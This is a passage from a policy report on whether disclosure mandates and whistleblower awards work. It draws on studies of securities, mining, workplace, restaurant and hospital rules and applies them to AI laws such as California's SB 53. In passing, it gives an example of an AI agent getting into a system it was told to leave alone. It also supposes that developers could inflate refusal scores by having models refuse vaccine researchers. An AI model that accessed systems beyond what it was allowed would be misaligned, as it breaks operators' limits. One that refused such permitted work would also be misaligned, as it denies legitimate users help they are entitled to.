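Older disclosure laws cover thousands of firms, so economists can make comparisons that aren't possible with the few frontier AI developers. Many of their studies are natural experiments, in which a rule changes for some firms but not others and researchers compare the two groups before and after. The securities studies go back furthest and mostly measure financial effects on investors. Researchers have written less about mines, workplaces, restaurants and hospitals, but there they could count injuries and illnesses, which are closer to the harms that worry AI legislators.

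### The first securities laws

Stigler and Benston both found that the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did little for investors, but neither had a good comparison group. In their review, *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, Leuz and Wysocki (2015) explain why. The laws applied to every company on an exchange at about the same time, during the Great Depression, so there were no similar, unaffected listed companies to study. Benston's comparison companies had chosen to publish their figures before the law required it, but the law affected them too by taking away that choice.

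Later work supported both sides. In 1981 Gregg Jarrell, like Stigler, found little difference in the returns on new shares, but he also found that registered bonds defaulted less often after the laws than before. Critics of the SEC replied that risky borrowers had been moving to private placements, in which a company sells its bonds directly to a few large investors and doesn't have to register them. The public market may have become safer partly because these borrowers had left it.

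In 2012, Robert Daines and Charles Jones compared exchange-listed companies with companies the laws didn't cover, whose shares traded over the counter (through dealers instead of on an exchange). Exchange-listed shares became easier to trade after the laws passed, relative to over-the-counter shares. But the improvement was often larger at companies that had already been publishing a required item than at companies the laws forced to start. If new facts had caused the improvement, we would expect the opposite. Leuz and Wysocki suggest that the legal duty may have made the companies that already published more credible, because they were now committed to publishing and someone would enforce it, or that the laws may not have caused the improvement at all. If the credibility explanation is right, SB 53 could have a similar benefit, even though it mostly turns existing practice into a duty.

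### The 1964 extension

Congress extended the reporting rules to larger over-the-counter companies in 1964. Listed companies had already followed these rules for 30 years, which gave researchers a comparison group. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen compared the two groups in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006). Between the law's proposal and the date it took effect, shares in the most affected companies beat those of similar listed companies by 11.5 to 22.1 percent. These shares also gained about 3.5 percent in the weeks around the news that the companies had begun to comply, and the companies' operating performance improved. The three economists concluded that mandatory disclosure makes managers focus more on shareholders' interests.

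Some of this gain may have come at the expense of company insiders, who could no longer take as much for themselves. That would benefit outside shareholders, but it wouldn't make the economy richer.

Robert Battalio and colleagues doubted in 2011 that there had been a gain at all. They studied over-the-counter companies that announced a move to the New York Stock Exchange. Before 1964, such a move brought many of these companies under the SEC's rules for the first time. If investors valued the rules, the announcement should have raised share prices more before 1964 than afterwards, but Battalio and colleagues found no significant difference. They attribute this to the dealers' own association, which already required most of these companies to send certified accounts to their shareholders. Leuz and Wysocki are not fully persuaded, because the SEC's requirements may have been stricter or better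 enforced. They would also expect similar gains to appear after 1964 if the 2006 result were only an accident of measuring returns over a long period, and no such gains appear. They want evidence on the 1964 law that doesn't depend on share prices.

### Companies that left to avoid reporting

The 1964 law exempted smaller companies, many of which were later quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic market that didn't require them to file reports with the SEC. A 1999 rule required them to start filing or leave. Bushee and Leuz (2005) studied the effects in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*. More than 2,600 companies, or 76 percent of that part of the market by Leuz and Wysocki's account, moved to the Pink Sheets, a less regulated market where their shares lost value and became harder to trade. Shares of companies that began filing to stay became easier to trade, but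 their prices also fell around the rule change. For most of these small companies, reporting cost more than it was worth to them.

Bulletin Board companies that already filed faced no new requirements under the rule, yet their shares rose and became easier to trade. Perhaps the market's reputation improved after the least open companies left. This is one of the few signs in the securities research that disclosure by some companies helps others, which is a large part of the case for making disclosure mandatory. But the evidence depends on a comparison with small NASDAQ companies, whose shares may have moved differently for other reasons.

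*The Twilight Zone* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes a later study, which found that shares became harder to trade and more likely to crash at each step down from the Bulletin Board to the Pink Sheets and then to the Grey Market, where disclosure rules are weakest. Weak companies may end up in the least demanding markets, so the researchers tried to account for this by following companies as they moved between markets. They still found that the rules mattered.

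### How much the securities evidence proves

Leuz and Wysocki call the evidence from these laws fairly mixed. Few studies can separate the effect of a rule from other influences, and Leuz and Wysocki think that adding more studies with the same flaws helps little. Researchers have hardly measured the benefits to the wider economy, although those benefits are the main justification for regulating.

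The effect of the SEC's Regulation Fair Disclosure is hard to separate from that of other events. Since October 2000, the rule has barred companies from telling favoured analysts important news before they tell the public. Some studies found that information became more evenly spread among investors in large companies. Others found that smaller and technology companies gave the market less information than before. But the technology crash, the Enron scandal and a change in how exchanges quoted prices all came within about two years of the rule. The rule also applied to every domestic company that reports to the SEC, which left no exempt group of such companies for comparison.

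João Granja's 2014 study of American banks, which Leuz and Wysocki rate more highly, had a better comparison group. In the National Banking era, which began in the 1860s, states started at different times to require disclosure from the banks they regulated. National banks in the same states already had their own rules, so Granja could compare the two groups to separate the effect of disclosure from local booms and panics. State-regulated banks failed less often after their state adopted disclosure. States that tightened disclosure may also have been supervising their banks more closely in other ways, but the result is one of the better signs that a financial mandate can reduce the risk of collapse.

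### Safety records in mining companies' reports

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public, so the law only made them more visible to investors.

A 2017 study by Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners didn't have to report to the SEC. According to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, safety citations per hour of inspection at the mines of 151 registered owners fell by about 11 percent relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13 percent. Productivity also fell, so the extra safety probably cost the companies something.

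*Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the research, found that companies lost an average of 0.39 percent of their value when they disclosed an imminent danger order, which a federal inspector issues to get miners out of a dangerous area. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $39 million, which is enough for a manager to notice.

Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* concludes that this approach seems to be working, but the timing is a reason for caution. In April 2010, three months before the act became law, an explosion at a mine owned by the listed company Massey Energy killed 29 people. Regulators and journalists may then have watched large listed companies more closely than small private owners, which could explain why the large companies improved. Leuz and Wysocki point out that this problem is common, because new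 disclosure rules tend to follow a disaster or scandal to which firms and markets are also reacting.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

In 2016, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1 percent of the 8 million American workplaces they were responsible for. In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. It didn't announce these cutoffs. The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications and named the employer, the violations and the fine.

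Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. An employer with $41,000 in penalties is probably much like one with $39,000, except that only the first gets a press release. After a press release, other workplaces nearby complied better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Johnson's 2017 draft gave a more cautious figure of at least 40 inspections, and estimated that violations fell by 73 percent at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres.

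The draft also tested why employers responded. Compliance improved substantially where unions were strong, even at workplaces without a union, but not at all where unions were weak. Employers seem to have feared what their workers would do with the news. The American Economic Association warns in an article on the research that press releases may work less well as unions decline and local newspapers struggle.

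This is the most convincing result among the safety studies, because employers just above and just below the cutoff were otherwise so similar. But the facts came from a government inspector rather than from the employers themselves, so the study is better evidence for publishing inspection results than for asking companies to write their own safety reports.

### Restaurant grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants post their latest health inspection grade in the window, starting in January 1998. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores then rose by about 5 percent. Once restaurants had grade cards, those with an A took in 5 percent more revenue than those with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne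 illnesses fell by 20 percent relative to the rest of California.

The fall in admissions made the study famous. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified debates about adopting restaurant grades and found that officials or commentators cited the study in 61 percent of them. The three researchers had themselves relied on the study when they planned a randomized trial in Seattle, but when they collected more years of data, the effect on admissions disappeared.

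Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which peaked in 1994. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, so it covered only part of the decline that followed. Ho and colleagues applied the same method to the Southern California counties that had not changed their grading rules and found almost the same drop in admissions. The original statistical model also assumed that, outside Los Angeles, admissions for food poisoning and for other digestive illnesses followed the same trend, when one was falling and the other rising. When Ho and colleagues used a suitable comparison group and removed that assumption, the estimated benefit shrank to about zero.

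Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles did fall compared with central and Northern California. They accepted that the fall did not differ significantly from that in the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene there too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles and that the main source of the outbreak appears to have been a single large egg ranch. The outbreak is the better explanation because admissions had been falling for more than three years before the first grade card went up.

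Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to rule out the possibility that scores rose because inspectors became more generous once a bad grade could drive customers away. Without that data, higher scores don't prove that the kitchens were cleaner. The Transparency Policy Project (2015) reports that Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. However, Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study that credits the letter grades the city introduced in 2010 with preventing infections.

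Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule. Until they did, inspectors there issued the same grade cards, but restaurants could choose whether to display them. Jin and Leslie found that scores in these cities rose nearly as much as under the mandate, though they warn that the restaurants may have been preparing for a mandate they expected soon. Still, the result fits the theory of unraveling. Once an official has inspected and graded every restaurant, customers know that a restaurant that doesn't display its card has a grade to hide. Compulsory inspection may therefore have mattered more than compulsory display.

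### Hospital report cards

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on how patients fared after heart bypass surgery at each hospital. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to compare heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere. Patients and hospitals became better matched, but hospitals did fewer bypass operations on severely ill people and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover. Care became more expensive and results got worse, particularly for the sickest. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. They leave open whether surgeons later learned enough from the report cards to make up for the harm.

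A hospital's published surgical death rate can fall while more of its patients die. In an invented example, a hospital operates on 800 ordinary patients, of whom 2 percent die, and 200 very sick ones, of whom 15 percent die. That is 46 deaths and a published rate of 4.6 percent. If the hospital stops operating on the very sick, its published rate drops to 2 percent. But if a quarter of those 200 patients die under the weaker treatment they get instead, total deaths rise from 46 to 66.

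A state can correct for this by adjusting the death rate for how ill the patients were. The adjustment has to be very good, though, because surgeons can turn away patients who show signs of weakness that don't appear in the records.

### What the successful mandates had in common

A clear measure helps people use what a company discloses. Diners can understand a letter grade in a restaurant window, and a newspaper can report that a Georgia poultry plant faced a fine of $73,275 in 2009. But the measure also has to be hard to improve without making anyone safer. Hospital report cards used a simple measure, the death rate after surgery, but hospitals could lower it without making patients safer. Leuz and Wysocki describe a related finding by Susan Lu, who showed in 2012 that when a product has several kinds of quality, firms put more effort into those the public can see and less into the rest.

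For disclosure to work, somebody also has to be able to penalize a bad result. Workers could penalize employers where unions were strong, and investors could penalize mining companies. Patients choosing a nursing home seem to have had much less effect. Ho and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which report cards led patients to choose better homes, but only to a minimal extent.

Campaigners, like customers, can sometimes make a disclosure rule effective. British law required companies to list their subsidiaries, but many left some out, and the rule had little effect until an activist group used it. A study by Scott Dyreng and colleagues, which Leuz and Wysocki summarize, describes how the group pressed these companies to publish complete lists and then shamed those with subsidiaries in tax havens. The companies it targeted later reported higher tax rates.

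In the restaurant, workplace and mining cases, government inspectors also produced much of the information. A company could hide a fault from an inspector, but it couldn't choose the questions or write up the results. Under SB 53, developers do both. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will make its law more like the older mandates, though the auditor won't have to test the model.

Thresholds can produce perverse results even when the measure is sound. Leuz and Wysocki report evidence that some companies invested less to stay small enough to be exempt from parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the accounting law Congress passed after Enron. A frontier developer is unlikely to give up growth to stay below $500 million in revenue, but the limit on computing power would be easier to avoid.

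### Applying the evidence to AI

Only a handful of companies count as large frontier developers, whereas Johnson could compare thousands of workplaces and even the mining study had 151 registered owners. Leuz and Wysocki recommend that legislators introduce new rules for different firms at different times, so that researchers can measure the effect. Granja could use this method because each state regulated its own banks. The method won't work with state AI laws, because the same developers sell their models in every state and California's law already covers them. A regulator could instead choose at random which of a developer's models get an outside audit, then compare how often the audited and unaudited models go wrong.

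A mine's injuries are fairly easy to count, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, and developers would try to look good on whichever measure a law picked. Suppose the law made them publish how often a model refuses questions about dangerous pathogens. A developer could improve its score by refusing vaccine researchers too, much as hospitals improved theirs by turning away very sick patients. The researchers would lose a useful tool, and a determined attacker might still get past the refusals.

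Because catastrophes are rare, a mandate could reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe for decades without anyone being able to show it. Even ordinary serious incidents may be too few to reveal an effect. The table below gives the years of data a researcher would need, both before and after a disclosure law, for the expected fall in incidents to be twice the usual size of a chance variation. It assumes that incidents happen independently and that the law reduces them by 11 percent, the same percentage by which the mining rule appears to have reduced citations.

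| Incidents a year before the law | Incidents a year after it | Years of data needed before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.9 | About 62 |
| 100 | 89 | About 6 |
| 1,000 | 890 | Less than 1 |

Researchers therefore need to count smaller failures, as the mining study did with citations. California's narrow definition of a reportable incident makes this difficult. A duty to log near misses, such as an agent getting into a system it was told to leave alone, would give researchers much more data. They would still have to show that fewer near misses mean a lower risk of catastrophe, which isn't certain. They would also have to account for companies recording more incidents at first because they have started looking harder.

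Most of the securities studies, like Stigler's, measured only what investors gained, so they can't show whether disclosure protects people who aren't investors from harms such as a pathogen. The mining study is more useful because it found that investors' attention was associated with fewer injuries to workers. But a dangerous mine can lose money quickly through fines and closures, while an AI model that endangers the public may not. A privately held developer also has no public share price for investors to push down in response.

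Johnson's finding about workers may apply better to AI developers. They compete hard for a small number of researchers, who have bargaining power even without a union because they can leave for a rival or refuse to work on a project. If a regulator published proof that one company had skipped its safety tests, staff at other companies might start questioning their own employers. This is a guess based on a study of factories and building sites. AI researchers who stand to lose valuable shares may also be less willing to challenge their employers than their bargaining power suggests.

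The warnings apply to AI more easily than the estimates of benefit do. We can't predict SB 53's effect on model failures from an 11 percent fall in mining citations. But developers have the same reasons as hospitals to improve their published numbers in the easiest way, and more freedom to do it, because they choose the tests. They can also move their risks out of public view, as bond issuers did with private placements and small companies did with the Pink Sheets. In California, a developer can do this by keeping its strongest model for its own staff, because a model used only internally needs no public transparency report. If legislators tighten the rules on released models without covering internal ones, they will make that choice more attractive.

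These studies compared mandates with voluntary disclosure, or with publishing the same facts somewhere less prominent. They support making companies submit to inspection and then publishing the results, at least where someone can act on them. Because none of them compared a mandate with a reward, they don't show whether a bounty for the same facts would have done better or worse.

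## Do cash awards bring insiders forward?

Whistleblower awards have a longer record than any other way of paying for hidden facts. The United States has shared recoveries with private informers under the False Claims Act since 1863, and has offered awards for tips about securities fraud since 2010. Researchers can therefore study whether money makes employees more likely to report. Almost all their evidence concerns conduct that was already illegal, so it applies directly to using awards to enforce rules, but only indirectly to paying for facts that no rule covers.

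### From tip to payment at the SEC

Congress created the SEC's programme in the Dodd-Frank Act, after the financial crisis. It works in five steps:

1. A person sends the SEC information about a possible violation. Anyone who wants both anonymity and an award must go through a lawyer.
2. Staff sort the tips and pass the promising ones to investigators. The whistleblower may then spend months explaining transactions and pointing to witnesses.
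3. If the case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice, and the whistleblower has 90 days to claim an award.
4. Staff recommend an award or a refusal. The claimant can object before the commissioners decide.
5. The whistleblower receives between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. It comes from a fund that lawbreakers' penalties have paid for.

According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a whistleblower normally gets the full 30 percent if the largest possible award is no more than $5 million. The SEC pays less to people who waited too long to report or took part in the misconduct, and it reduced 12 awards for these reasons that year. It pays nothing to someone who speaks up only after investigators have asked. One whistleblower helped staff understand a complicated set of companies and won an award, but received no money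 because the SEC had not collected any.

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the fiscal year ending September 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. The same two had sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips the year before, so tips from everyone else rose from about 11,000 to 15,000. Only 11 percent of all tips in fiscal 2025 were mainly about companies' disclosures and accounts, the category closest to a false safety report.

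The awards have varied much more than the tips. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026), and those for 2026 come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

| Fiscal year | Awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68 | $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
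| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

A few large awards dominate these averages. Wang found that by early August 2026, three people had received nearly 90 percent of that year's award money, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each. In fiscal 2025, the SEC made 48 awards and refused 275 people, so about one claimant in seven received an award.

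Tips from ordinary senders rose by more than a third in the same year that the award total fell by three-quarters. This suggests that a programme can keep attracting tips in a year when it pays out much less. It doesn't show that money is unimportant, because awards are usually for tips sent years earlier and few employees follow the annual totals.

Future awards may shrink because penalties have fallen. The law firm Orrick (2026) puts the SEC's civil penalties for fiscal 2025 at $1.3 billion, after some exclusions. The SEC (2026) reports $343 million in civil penalties for fiscal 2026, as well as orders for $752 million in illegal profits and interest. These figures cover all SEC enforcement, including cases that began without a tip.

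### Suits in the government's name

An SEC whistleblower can't make the agency bring a case, but the False Claims Act lets insiders bring one themselves. Lawyers call these qui tam suits, and the person who brings one is a relator.

The relator files the suit in secret and sends it only to the government, which has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over. If it declines, the relator can continue alone. A company that loses pays three times the government's loss plus penalties, and the relator typically receives 15 to 30 percent of the recovery. Relators filed a record 1,297 suits in fiscal 2025, up from 980 the year before, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. These and earlier suits produced more than $5.3 billion in settlements and judgments that year.

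That total could shrink on appeal. Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) notes that six cases made up nearly 60 percent of the year's recoveries under the act, and that defendants are appealing judgments worth more than $2.8 billion in three of them. More than $2.2 billion came from suits that the government had declined to join. If those judgments survive, private lawyers will have won a lot of money in cases that officials left to them.

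The government can still end a suit it opposes. Brook Jackson joined Ventavia, a company running trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, in September 2020. Within about two weeks, she had complained about breaches of the trial rules, first to her supervisors and then to the Food and Drug Administration. Ventavia fired her the day she contacted the agency, saying she was not a good fit. She sued on the government's behalf. The government first declined to join, then stepped in to have the case dismissed, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden its agencies. In November 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal and also rejected her retaliation claim (Willett, 2026, *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*).

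Whether or not Jackson's claims have merit, the case matters for employees of AI developers that sell models to federal agencies. If an employee sued over false safety claims, the administration could ask a court to dismiss the suit for conflicting with the administration's AI policy.

The 2024 Florida ruling against these suits came in a case brought by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor who had accused her employer of exaggerating how ill its patients were to get more money from Medicare, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*. The judge reasoned that a relator acts as a federal officer, and that the Constitution requires the president, a court or a department head to appoint such officers.

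The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Florida, reversed that ruling on September 1, 2026. It held that a relator has no continuing government position and so is not an officer. It left the trial judge to decide two other objections, both about the president's control over enforcing the law. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) reports that every appeals court to decide the question has upheld these suits, but a challenge is pending in the Third Circuit and three Supreme Court justices have expressed doubts. The firm expects the Supreme Court to settle the matter, but for now relators can sue throughout the country.

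### Who exposes fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) provides the best-known evidence on awards. It examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identifies who first exposed each one. Employees exposed about 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. The SEC had no general award programme at the time.

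The government pays for much of health care, so employees who expose fraud there can often sue under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care but only 14 percent in other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the money employees can win in these suits.

The gap could have other causes. Many people may handle a false medical bill, while only a few executives may know about false accounts. Health care also made up only a small part of the sample, and the researchers could study only frauds that somebody had exposed. Still, the gap is large and appears where theory predicts. The employees also had good reason to want compensation. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported losing their job, leaving under pressure or having their duties changed.

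Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez Cavazos addressed the problem of comparing industries in a 2021 study of more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits. They compared court regions that differed in how much whistleblowers could expect to gain. Where the expected reward was larger, insiders filed more suits, and the government investigated them for longer and joined a larger share. If bigger rewards had mainly attracted weak claims, we would expect the government to have joined a smaller share.

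### Deterrence

An award can also reduce misconduct without anyone claiming it, if managers fear that their own staff might. Jetson Leder-Luis tested this with Medicare claims data in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* For several large whistleblower suits, each about a particular way of overbilling, he compared spending on the disputed treatments with spending on similar care that no suit had targeted. In an early version of the paper, he estimated that suits with $1.9 billion in settlements saved Medicare $18.9 billion over the following five years.

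The estimate covers successful suits against expensive practices, so an average suit probably saves much less. It also attributes the whole effect to whistleblowers, although prosecutors, publicity and new billing rules may have contributed.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied company accounts in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). They needed a comparison group because the SEC programme covered every listed company from the start. Some states already had false claims acts, which could reward an employee who exposed a fraud against the state. If a state pension fund owned shares in a company, false accounts could count as such a fraud. Companies in which these states' pension funds held shares had therefore faced paid whistleblowers before 2010, so the federal programme changed less for them than for others.

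Accounting fraud fell by between 12 and 22 percent at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. The real fall may have been larger, because researchers can count only the frauds that are discovered, and awards should bring more of them to light. But pension funds don't choose companies at random, and the Dodd-Frank Act changed many other rules at once, so the awards may not have caused the whole fall.

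Both studies suggest that awards deter misconduct, but investigators already knew how to recognise and punish that misconduct. A hospital that stops overbilling gives up the extra money, whereas an AI developer can avoid exposure by testing less or showing fewer people the results.

### Money and conscience

Many people who report misconduct do it because they think it is right. Payment could deter them by making them look or feel greedy, an effect economists call crowding out.

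*Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), by Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo, describes a laboratory experiment on whether rewards lead employees to report wrongdoing. Participants acted as members of a firm that could earn more by breaking the rules, at the expense of other participants who represented the public. An employee who knew about the violation could report it. The researchers varied whether reporting earned a reward, whether the public could express approval or disapproval, and how well the public understood the harm.

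Rewards made reporting considerably more common and did little to weaken people's other motives for reporting. Public judgment encouraged reporting when the public understood the harm, but discouraged it otherwise. It could therefore discourage AI insiders, because few outsiders could tell whether a leaked test result was alarming or routine. An insider might expect to be judged disloyal instead of being credited with a useful warning.

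Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel found a less favourable result in *The Incentives Matrix* (2010). They gave more than 2,000 employees descriptions of misconduct under different legal rules and asked what they would do. In some cases, offering money made employees less willing to report, particularly when the misconduct itself already made them want to act. A small award could therefore make safety researchers who are already alarmed by what they have seen less likely to report than no award would. But Feldman and Lobel measured what people said they would do, and no participants in either study had to risk their careers.

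Felix Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which Beri and Baker cite, concludes that rewards make people more likely to report but finds conflicting evidence on whether they crowd out other motives for reporting.

Beri and Baker studied whistleblowers' motives in 30 real cases, drawn at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They read interviews and news reports on each case. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, 33 percent had a grudge and 27 percent had a financial motive. Only one person, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud, may have acted for money alone.

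Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. Most therefore had no award to consider, so these figures don't show that money is a weak incentive. *Beri and Baker* also mention a study of 26 people who exposed drug companies, most of whom could expect a share of the recovery. They too gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons, and half had stress-related health problems.

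Employers retaliated against 57 to 67 percent of the whistleblowers in the 30 cases, and at least four people received death threats. Where the sources were clear enough to judge, 13 of 18 whistleblowers feared retaliation and 12 of 17 doubted that anyone would act on their report. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83 percent had done so by their last report.

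The sample has serious limits, as *Beri and Baker* acknowledge. Every case involved a successful report, and the lists favour famous cases. That probably explains why only 13 percent of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, since anonymous sources rarely become famous. Most of the cases were American, and none was more recent than 2020 or came from a frontier AI developer. Above all, successful reports can't show how many other people were deterred by the same obstacles. To learn that, researchers would have to find employees who knew about misconduct and kept quiet.

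### Britain says no, then pays for tax tips

In 2013, a parliamentary commission on banking asked British regulators to consider American-style awards. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority visited the American agencies and rejected the idea in July 2014. They saw no empirical evidence that awards increased the number or quality of reports. They also argued that awards would help only the few people whose information led to a large fine, would be costly to administer and might encourage malicious reports or entrapment. Staff hoping for a payment might also hold back from warning their own company.

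Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo replied in *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* that the regulators had overlooked existing research, including the findings on health care, and had presented several conjectures as established problems. The worry about internal reporting, for example, fits poorly with the SEC's experience. In its reports from the years after the British decision, about four-fifths of the employees who won awards had first reported the matter internally.

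Nyreröd and Spagnolo make the stronger case on whether awards produce useful information. The regulators' point about who benefits is harder to answer, because most whistleblowers never receive an award but still need legal help and protection from dismissal.

Other British agencies have since moved towards awards. The Competition and Markets Authority, which already paid for information about cartels, raised its maximum payment from £100,000 to £250,000 in 2023. In November 2025, the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, introduced a scheme for serious tax avoidance and evasion. It can pay informants 15 to 30 percent of the tax it recovers if that is at least £1.5 million. Both agencies enforce clear legal duties, and the tax authority can also measure a tip's value by the tax recovered. A tip about a lawful but dangerous AI model would reveal no breach of a legal duty and would have no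 comparable measure of value.

### What AI insiders have faced

AI developers pay much of their staff's compensation in shares, so they can punish people who leave. Vox reported in May 2024 that the agreement Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign at OpenAI also barred departing employees from mentioning that it existed. He said the shares he put at risk made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman apologized for the terms and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and OpenAI then released former staff from their promise to keep quiet. But the agreements came to light only after other people had signed them and stayed silent.

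The Right to Warn letter of June 2024, which Kokotajlo signed, asked companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through pay or shares
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise
- a culture that allows current and former employees to criticize the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
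- no retaliation against people who go public after other channels have failed

The letter's 13 signatories, six of whom withheld their names, did not ask for awards. The letter is good evidence of what one group of safety-minded employees thought they lacked, but people willing to sign a public letter may care less about money than their colleagues do.

Outsiders can struggle to tell whether a company has punished someone for a warning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company dismissed him in April 2024 partly because he had sent its board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

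A larger dispute followed on October 9, 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts. OpenAI called it a breach of trust and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they were concerned that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

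The public can't decide between these accounts without seeing the messages and the company's rules. Other employees also have to judge the risk without seeing them, and some may now hesitate to give an evaluator an awkward fact.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 gives most AI employees only partial protection. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the act protects any employee who reports a violation of it to the authorities. But only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected if they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The act doesn't specify how many staff this includes, so an engineer on another team who notices such a danger can't be sure of protection.

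The danger must also meet the act's narrow definition of a catastrophic risk, and few employees could calculate the likely deaths or damage before reporting it. By contrast, New York's general whistleblower law covers a serious danger to even one person.

SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, though developers often hire them to test models. The act also limits who may receive a report about catastrophic risk. An employee can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Private evaluators such as METR are not listed, so the act would not clearly protect an employee who gave METR information without the company's permission.

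Employees who qualify gain useful rights. Once they show that their report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way anyway, and a court can order the company to stop retaliating. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform the board every quarter. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large developer, and a lawsuit by the employee is the larger threat.

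A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, with a matching bill in the House. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Someone who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not use employment contracts to remove these rights, but the bill offers no awards. Congress had not passed it when Sayidali and colleagues argued for such protection in 2026.

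### Money, protection or someone who can act

An employee who reports a danger usually wants two things, compensation for the risk and some effect on the danger. Both depend on whether the agency can act. A simple rule brings these together. Let q be the chance that the agency acts, A the award, M the amount the employee would personally pay to see the danger dealt with, r the chance of retaliation and L the loss if it comes. An employee who weighs these on average will report if:

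q × (A + M) > r × L

The example below uses invented figures. The employee could lose $2 million and faces a 60 percent chance of retaliation. The employee values action on the danger at $1 million, and the agency has a 20 percent chance of acting. The award is $300,000, about the most that a 30 percent share of one SB 53 penalty could provide.

| Situation | Average gain | Average loss | Does the employee report? |
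|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $260,000 | $1.2 million | No |
| Award doubles | $320,000 | $1.2 million | No |
| Chance of retaliation halves | $260,000 | $600,000 | No |
| Agency acts in 80 percent of cases | $1.04 million | $1.2 million | No |
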